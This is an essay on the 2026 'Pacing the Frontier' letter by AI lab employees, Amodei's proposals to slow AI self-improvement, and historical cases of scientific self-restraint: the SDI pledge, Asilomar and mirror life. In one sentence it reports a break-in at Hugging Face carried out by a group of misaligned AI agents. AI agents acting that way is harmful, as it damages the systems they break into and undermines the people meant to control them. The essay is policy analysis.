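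SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that all the signers worked at companies building advanced AI. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and several of Anthropic's founders. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and counted 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 267 (24%) signed anonymously. The list had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

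The signers were a small share of the workforce. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask. Trask divided the signatures on the first evening by each company's employee count on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. These figures are rough because LinkedIn counts are unreliable and some of the Google signers worked in other parts of the company.

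Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios. So signers at these two companies were agreeing with their managers, unlike the Google employees who protested against military contracts. Meta's chief scientist, by contrast, signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg accused rival laboratories of discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

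The signers disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that slowing AI on purpose could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take.

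The organisers got this breadth of support by asking only for the option to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the result soft-pedalling and compared it to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and announce that it "could help create dramatically better commutes". Mowshowitz shares much of his alarm but thinks the organisers got about as much as they could from such prominent people, since asking for the option to "stop" would have lost them many signatures. Both points seem right. The letter is strong evidence that many insiders want a way to slow down, but it gives little indication of how many would use it.

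### Why the first signatures matter

Someone deciding whether to sign may care more about who has already signed than about the wording. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will, and it is 0 for someone willing to act first.

Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people who might riot, but it works equally well for 100 employees deciding whether to sign a letter. Suppose their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 signs first. That signature is enough for the employee with threshold 1 to sign, two signatures are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

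Now suppose that the employee with threshold 1 waits for two signatures instead. The first employee signs, but nobody else will sign a letter with only one name on it. The two companies differ in only one employee's threshold, but an outsider who saw 100 signatures at one and 1 at the other would probably conclude that their employees held very different views.

Let *F*(*n*) be the number of people whose threshold is *n* or less. If *n* people have signed, more will sign as long as *F*(*n*) is greater than *n*, and signing stops when *F*(*n*) equals *n*. In the first company, *F*(*n*) is *n* + 1 for every *n* up to 99. In the second, *F*(1) is 1, so signing stops after one signature.

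An organiser can rescue the second letter by persuading one more person to sign at the start. If the employee with threshold 50 does so, the letter has two signatures, which is enough for both people who were waiting for two. The total rises to four, then six, until everyone has signed. In the model any extra signer would do, but in a real company a chief scientist's signature probably reassures more people than a new recruit's.

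"Pacing the Frontier" launched with over a thousand signatures, with famous scientists at the top, so that nobody had to be the first to sign alone. Several signers also hoped to change what colleagues expected of one another, in Bicchieri's terms. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped to establish "common knowledge", meaning that people know something and also know that others know it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in both America and China saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

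Publishing the list doesn't seem to have started a large cascade. The list grew by only 190 names, or 17%, in the next five days. Perhaps the organisers had already reached most people who would sign, or perhaps the cascade happened earlier, while they were collecting names in private. The number of people who didn't sign is also hard to interpret. If 40 people at a company of 1,000 sign, the other 960 may think the letter is nonsense, or they may have no objection but each be waiting for it to reach 100 signatures.

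Signing is also much easier than slowing down. Suppose five companies each have a threshold of 4, meaning each would slow its research if the other four did. None starts, even if they all understand one another's views. They need an agreement that takes effect for all five at once, and a way to catch anyone who cheats. This is the best argument for asking for verification tools first, because a company that can't check on its rivals has little reason to trust such an agreement.

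### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026, Amodei went further than the letter and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed his call, while policymakers reacted less uniformly.

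On 30 November he set out ideas for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a dangerous release or training run. The legislation would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable.

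Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. He wanted slower progress, with time to make each generation of models safe.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model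 that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable.

### What six weeks buys

Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a computer model to estimate how far the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

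That is about 5% to 7% of the 42 days. The gap exists mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas in the meantime and use what they learn in the model they start training in January. The 14-day wait looks less impressive but could have a larger effect if Anthropic repeated it for each new model.

| Waiting period before using a new model for AI research | Median delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Median delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
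|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposed law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These forecasts are highly uncertain, and the second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland and colleagues want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, which could incline them to find his measures inadequate. But they praise the waiting periods, so they evidently don't dismiss everything Anthropic does.

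Their estimate also leaves out the purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop foreign spies from stealing its model, the delay could be very useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Outsiders would have to judge its usefulness by what the company did with the time.

They might first want to know whether the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle this more reliably by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with what it did.

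### How much the letter contributed

The delay was a change in an employer's decision that affected what researchers worked on. It came four months after the letter, and one signer, Nicholas Joseph, leads pretraining at Anthropic. But several causes other than the letter could explain the delay.

Anthropic held much the same position before the letter was written. On 4 June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the company argued in research that month that the world lacked tools to pace this acceleration. The signers made almost the same point seven weeks later, so on this point the letter seems to have followed the company's thinking.

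Amodei said he changed his mind in September because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He did not give the letter as a reason. OpenAI had also lost time to its own pauses after the break-in, so a delay put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, announced on 9 September, days before Amodei's first essay, that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*. Senior colleagues supported him publicly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science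 at Anthropic and had also signed in July, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Giving up equity may have made Coxon's resignation more persuasive than a signature. But the resignation can't fully explain Amodei's essay either, because an essay with a three-step plan probably took more than a few days to prepare.

The letter's clearest effect was on wording. Amodei used its title for both of his essays and linked to it in the first. "Pacing" is easier for a company to endorse than "pausing" because it doesn't commit anyone to stopping. The letter may also have made it safer for him to speak, because he knew senior scientists at OpenAI, Google and Meta had already taken a similar position in public. That would be a threshold effect among executives, but there is no direct evidence that he was waiting for them.

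Comparing the companies doesn't show whether the letters affected their decisions. Anthropic had the highest share of signers and delayed a training run without an incident forcing it to. However, Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI, so the same culture could have produced both the signatures and the delay, which would be another selection effect. Minutes of the meetings where managers decided on the delay would be better evidence than the number of signatures.

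The letter was also addressed to the government, and Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*, was among the members of Congress who supported it. Amodei's November essay mentions White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord that encouraged companies to accept embedded evaluators. Both could help with a later agreement, but neither gives anyone the means to slow AI development across several countries. It is unclear whether the letter prompted these steps, since the July break-in had given officials an obvious reason to act.

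### Objections to the letter

Some critics suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies get the government to write rules that protect them from new competitors. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and executives helped write and promote this letter. Several signers shared the concern. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted", and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many plans for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands.

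The letter contains too little detail to show who would benefit, but Amodei's proposals are easier to judge. His waiting period would apply to the companies with the most capable models, including his own, and would give slower competitors time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes using federal law to override most state rules on AI safety or to weaken companies' liability for harm. A company looking only for protection would probably want both. But Anthropic could still gain if the government restricted Chinese rivals and made Anthropic's existing practices compulsory for everyone else.

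China is a problem for any plan to slow down. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories held back. The signers answer that the effort has to be international, and Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. China would have to want one, but it has called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

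Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected more simply that the companies "could just stop". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used a hypothetical example to defend Anthropic's decision to continue. The commenter argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead, but only 60% with a less careful company in the lead, Anthropic would lower the chance by 20 percentage points by stopping alone.

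The example assumes that stopping would have no influence on the others. Suppose there is a chance *s* that they would follow, and that a joint slowdown would have a 95% chance of going well. The chance of things going well after stopping is then 0.95*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*), which is more than 0.8 when *s* is above about 57%. Anthropic may well be right that *s* is much lower than this. But each company also has to judge how careful it is compared with its rivals, and each can conclude that the world is safer if it stays in the lead. They would then all continue, including those that are wrong about how careful they are.

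Amodei also argues for staying in the race because a leading company can get others to improve. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. This would be a useful way to turn researchers' preferences into changes at other companies, much as Amazon's recruiter learned something from Anna Geiduschek's refusal, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice merely to fit in at Anthropic, and adds that by racing to lead, the company also makes its rivals race faster towards superintelligence.

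Ordinary employees can't stop a company by themselves, so Sinofsky's objection applies less to most signers than to Amodei. They could still have made a commitment about their own work, but the letter contains none, so signers could keep training models without breaking a promise. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's article about the letter contrasted it with the one OpenAI employees signed in November 2023, after the company's board had dismissed Altman. Almost the entire staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he returned within days. The board could grant that request immediately and would have lost the company by refusing. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for something much harder, and its signers did not say what they would do if they didn't get it.

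## Refusals and pauses by physicists and biologists

The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" promised nothing about their own work, but scientists outside AI have sometimes gone further. In the 1980s, thousands of American physicists, engineers and computer scientists refused money for a missile defence programme. A decade earlier, biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to stop anyone from creating mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life.

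### The pledge to refuse Star Wars money

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, soon began trying to recruit universities. In 1988, the magazine Science for the People reported that James Ionson, who ran SDI's science office, had said the office was "trying to sell something to Congress" and that a grant to somebody at MIT would give it "something real to sell".

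In the summer of 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept" funds from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In the text, which the American Physical Society has reproduced, they argued that researchers who took the money would lend their institution's name to a dubious programme and help it win support in Congress. The organisers therefore wanted to deny SDI respectability at least as much as they wanted to deny it labour.

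Signers of the SDI pledge could easily tell whether they were keeping it, because researchers know which office pays for their work. Signers of the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, by contrast, have to decide what counts as "support". But the SDI pledge restricted only the source of funding. In *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Charles describes a Cornell electrical engineer who saw SDI as a way to pay for his research on semiconductor crystals. A colleague who grew the same crystals with another agency's money would have kept the pledge.

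By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed. Physicists in these departments could see that most of their colleagues were refusing too, whereas the signers of the pledge against Google and Amazon were scattered and could not.

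Staff at government and industrial laboratories had less freedom to refuse. They seldom controlled where their funding came from, so for some of them a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. About 2,100 laboratory staff signed a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

Despite the pledge, many physicists supported research on missile defence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was critical of SDI, paid a polling firm to telephone 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Those polled considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Some opponents of SDI also disliked the pressure on colleagues. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina expressed deep concerns about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research.

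### Whether SDI lost money or researchers

After the pledge had circulated for months, the SDI office still had more applicants than it could fund. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that researchers had sent it 3,000 unsolicited proposals in early 1986 alone, and that it could afford to fund only one in ten. Another 2,700 applicants would have had to withdraw before the office had money left over. Ionson said that most signers worked in irrelevant fields, and that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one.

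He had an obvious reason to play down the boycott. His superior, General James Abrahamson, was more candid in the autumn of 1986, saying that the campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. Physics Today reported that the SDI office and the rest of the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of American physics research at the time.

The organisers wanted to influence Congress, so its decisions are a better test of the pledge than the number of applicants. The table uses figures from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-08*. American fiscal years start the previous October, so Congress decided the 1985 budget before the pledge existed.

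| Fiscal year | Requested, $ billion | Appropriated, $ billion | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |

SDI's budget rose every year until 1990, so the pledge did not shrink the programme. But Congress granted a smaller share of the requested budget in the two years after the organisers announced their results. If it had kept granting about 76%, SDI would have received roughly $0.8 billion more over those two years.

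Only part of that sum can be credited to the pledge. An aide who worked on SDI told Science for the People that he could not separate the boycott's effect from other influences, "but it all adds up". The laboratory scientists' letter reached Congress in the same period, and in April 1987 the American Physical Society published a study concluding that laser weapons needed at least another decade of research before anyone could tell whether they would work. The Democrats also won control of the Senate, and Congress may have resisted such a steep rise in any case.

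Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, attributes the cancellation of SDI in 1993 to political damage from expert opposition. She helped start the pledge, and she does not mention the collapse of the Soviet Union two years earlier, which had removed the main reason for the shield. The programme that replaced SDI received $2.8 billion for 1994, the same amount SDI had received for 1986.

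A few scientists did change their own work. Harrison Barrett, a physicist in Arizona, had worked on optical computing for 20 years but decided to concentrate on medical imaging because of the military's interest in his field. Richard Ruquist left a well-paid job at a defence contractor in 1987, after he calculated that the shield would be vulnerable and the government then announced plans to deploy it early. In their accounts, neither man gives the pledge as his reason. Barrett's funding had come from the Air Force, which the pledge didn't cover.

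### What computing professionals contributed

Computer scientists doubted SDI's software, just as physicists doubted its lasers. David Parnas, who had advised the Navy on computing since 1972, resigned in June 1985 from an SDI panel that paid him $1,000 a day. The introduction to his *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* explains that with his resignation letter he sent eight short essays on why nobody could trust the programs that would run the shield. He was the first scientist known to have quit after being hired by the SDI office, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. Another panel member, Charles Seitz, wasn't convinced either way about whether the system was feasible.

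Parnas was a persuasive witness because he didn't object to military work in general and was giving up money. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility circulated his essays. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reports that the group started as a mailing list at a Xerox research centre in 1981 and peaked at 3,100 members in 1988–89. Its members argued that engineers could never test the shield under real conditions, so its first full test would be a nuclear war.

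Computer scientists were much more welcoming to another military programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched in 1983. It aimed to use AI in an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Leaders of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility warned that AI systems might act inappropriately in situations their designers had not foreseen, but the programme still gained broad support. According to Finn and DuPont, DARPA's managers knew how to fund the field, and supporters thought the money could transform it for generations.

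The refusal to work on SDI did not grow into a general norm against military computing. An argument that a weapon won't work gives researchers no reason to refuse to build one that will. A Cornell mechanics professor who rejected all Pentagon money noticed this weakness at the time. He said that plenty of weapons do work, "which is all the more reason not to work on them".

### The halt on recombinant DNA experiments

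Biologists in the early 1970s had more direct control over the work that worried them. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned an experiment to combine DNA from a tumour virus with a common bacterium. Colleagues feared that the result might spread, and the laboratory abandoned the experiment. Her plan led to a first meeting on laboratory hazards in 1973, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Other researchers, including another of Berg's students, soon found easier ways to copy genes in bacteria, which would allow many more laboratories to do such experiments.

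In April 1974, Berg met a small group of scientists at MIT, including James Watson and David Baltimore. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The halt covered work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Biologists could carry on with most other research.

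Many scientists protested, but the halt was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No inspectors checked laboratories, so this claim seems to rest on the lack of known violations. It is still plausible, because the halt lasted only about seven months and a biologist who broke it would have had trouble publishing the result without admitting the violation.

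The conference took place at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Between 134 and 150 scientists attended, depending on the account, along with lawyers and journalists. They replaced the halt with a rule that precautions should match the estimated risk of each experiment. *CRISPR as agent* describes the most important result as a set of four levels of physical containment. Biologists could do most of the postponed experiments if their laboratories were secure enough.

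The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. A researcher who ignored them could lose her grant. This made an intrinsic measure extrinsic, since the guidelines also applied to biologists who thought the danger was exaggerated. But the NIH enforced them through grants, so a company that spent its own money could ignore them.

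### Historians' criticisms of Asilomar

On Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, several historians questioned whether it was a success to copy. People who want scientists to regulate themselves often treat it as one.

Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, doubts that the meeting was representative. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent. Meselson could have helped the others understand how governments might misuse the new techniques. Cobb also discusses the absence of Francis Crick and Niels Jerne. Even a larger scientific meeting would have left out most of the people an accident could have harmed.

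The organisers' motives were also mixed. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". They may have been worried about accidents too. But if fear of legislation helped to produce the halt, the halt is weak evidence that scientists will restrain themselves without such a threat. Watson came to regret supporting the halt and spent years campaigning against any law on the subject, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

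Asilomar was not free of commercial interests either. Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the halt, and Berg knew about it. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi argues that the early cloning experiments intensified the tension between safety and commercial interests. The biologists stopped before much money was at stake, but stopping would probably have been much harder five years later.

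In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that most histories overlook the local rules adopted in the Boston area after the Asilomar meeting, and that these rules helped the biotechnology industry grow there. A company deciding where to build a laboratory presumably prefers a city with clear rules to one that might ban its work after a protest. If Scheffler is right, the lasting achievement was to make the research acceptable. Campaigners who hope to slow AI down should therefore be careful about citing Asilomar, because its participants wanted to resume their research and soon did.

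It is also impossible to tell how many accidents the halt prevented. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than some biologists had feared, and the NIH later relaxed its guidelines, so, as with GPT-2, the absence of harm doesn't show that caution worked.

### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules, like human hands, can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the early enthusiasm for mirror organisms. The geneticist George Church and a co-author had suggested in a book that such organisms could not interact with other life, which would make them safe and useful for industry.

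In December 2024, Church and 37 colleagues published a warning that reached the opposite conclusion. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called for a broad discussion of the dangers, and a long technical report set out the evidence. The scientists feared that the immune systems and natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail against mirror bacteria. They concluded that nobody should create such organisms unless new evidence removed these concerns, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts.

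The first author, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal after studying the risks. She made that decision before the article appeared, so the article cannot have caused it. Most of her co-authors had no mirror cell project to abandon, and several were experts on immunity, ecology or biosecurity.

Adamala and colleagues had the advantage of acting early. They thought the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Researchers who refuse now give up a distant possibility, unlike the biologists of 1974, who postponed experiments they could have started that week.

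Official bodies have responded to the warning. In January 2025, Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting on mirror life, and in September, Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the warning's recommendations. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* also lists a UNESCO report that mentioned the risks and conferences in Paris and Manchester. The scientists who wrote the warning set up a fund for further discussions, and its deputy director sent a video message to a symposium in Tokyo, as *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports. These steps produced advice and discussion, but none by itself stops a laboratory from continuing or takes away its grant.

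John Glass, one of the authors, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that agreeing where to stop is harder. Individual mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) conclude that such molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. But there are many steps between a single molecule and a living cell, and each may have a legitimate use.

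In *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, Rigouts and Becker (2026) dissent and want to weigh the opportunities alongside the risks. The British expert meeting noted that people may not understand many of the dangers until a mirror organism exists, so experiments can't easily settle the matter. AI researchers are a little better off, since they can test a weaker model before they train a stronger one.

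### Conditions for self-restraint

The three cases differ from one another, and from AI research, in six conditions that could make self-restraint easier or harder.

| Condition | SDI pledge | Recombinant DNA halt | Mirror life | Training the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the group | Thousands of possible applicants | Relatively few laboratories | Very few groups | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
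| Commercial stakes | Modest for academics | Small but growing | Small for organisms, larger for molecules | The companies' main business |
| Cost of stopping | One source of grants | A delay of several months | A distant project | Possible loss of the lead |
| Control by funders | Funder wanted the work | Main American funder made rules | Funders could refuse | Companies and investors want the work |
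| Clarity of the line | Clear | Fairly clear | Clear for organisms, unclear for earlier steps | Unclear |
| Those warning did the work | Mostly not | Yes | Some had | Many do |

The SDI pledge shows that it is not enough for scientists to know exactly what to refuse. The SDI office wanted the research to continue and had plenty of other applicants. By contrast, the NIH shared the biologists' aim and could attach conditions to their grants to achieve it. AI companies have no equivalent funder. A government could instead use its power as a large customer, but in 2026 the Pentagon used that power to demand that Anthropic set fewer limits.

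The important difference between the biologists' pause and those at AI companies is that the 1974 halt applied to every laboratory at once, so those that complied did not fall behind. Anthropic delayed the training run for its next model while its competitors were free to carry on. Duration alone doesn't make AI a harder case, since the biologists stopped for about seven months, while OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay lasted weeks.

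A line for AI would also be harder to draw, because a model's dangerous abilities may appear gradually during training, whereas Berg and his colleagues could draw theirs by naming types of experiment. California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations is easier to check than a phrase such as "too dangerous", but as training methods improve, developers may be able to build an equally capable model with less computing power and stay below it.

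Finally, a warning works better when the people giving it have already stopped. Berg's laboratory had abandoned a worrying experiment before he asked anyone else to wait, and Adamala gave up her work on a mirror cell before she signed the warning. OpenAI similarly withheld the full GPT-2 model at first in 2019, although rivals soon published comparable models. By contrast, many prominent signers of the 2023 pause letter had no training run of their own to stop.

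Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since nearly all the conditions favoured the recombinant DNA halt. Mirror life may eventually provide a better test. If companies start making large profits from mirror molecules and biologists still refuse to take the last steps towards a mirror organism, that would suggest that a profitable industry close to dangerous research is less of an obstacle to restraint than it now seems.
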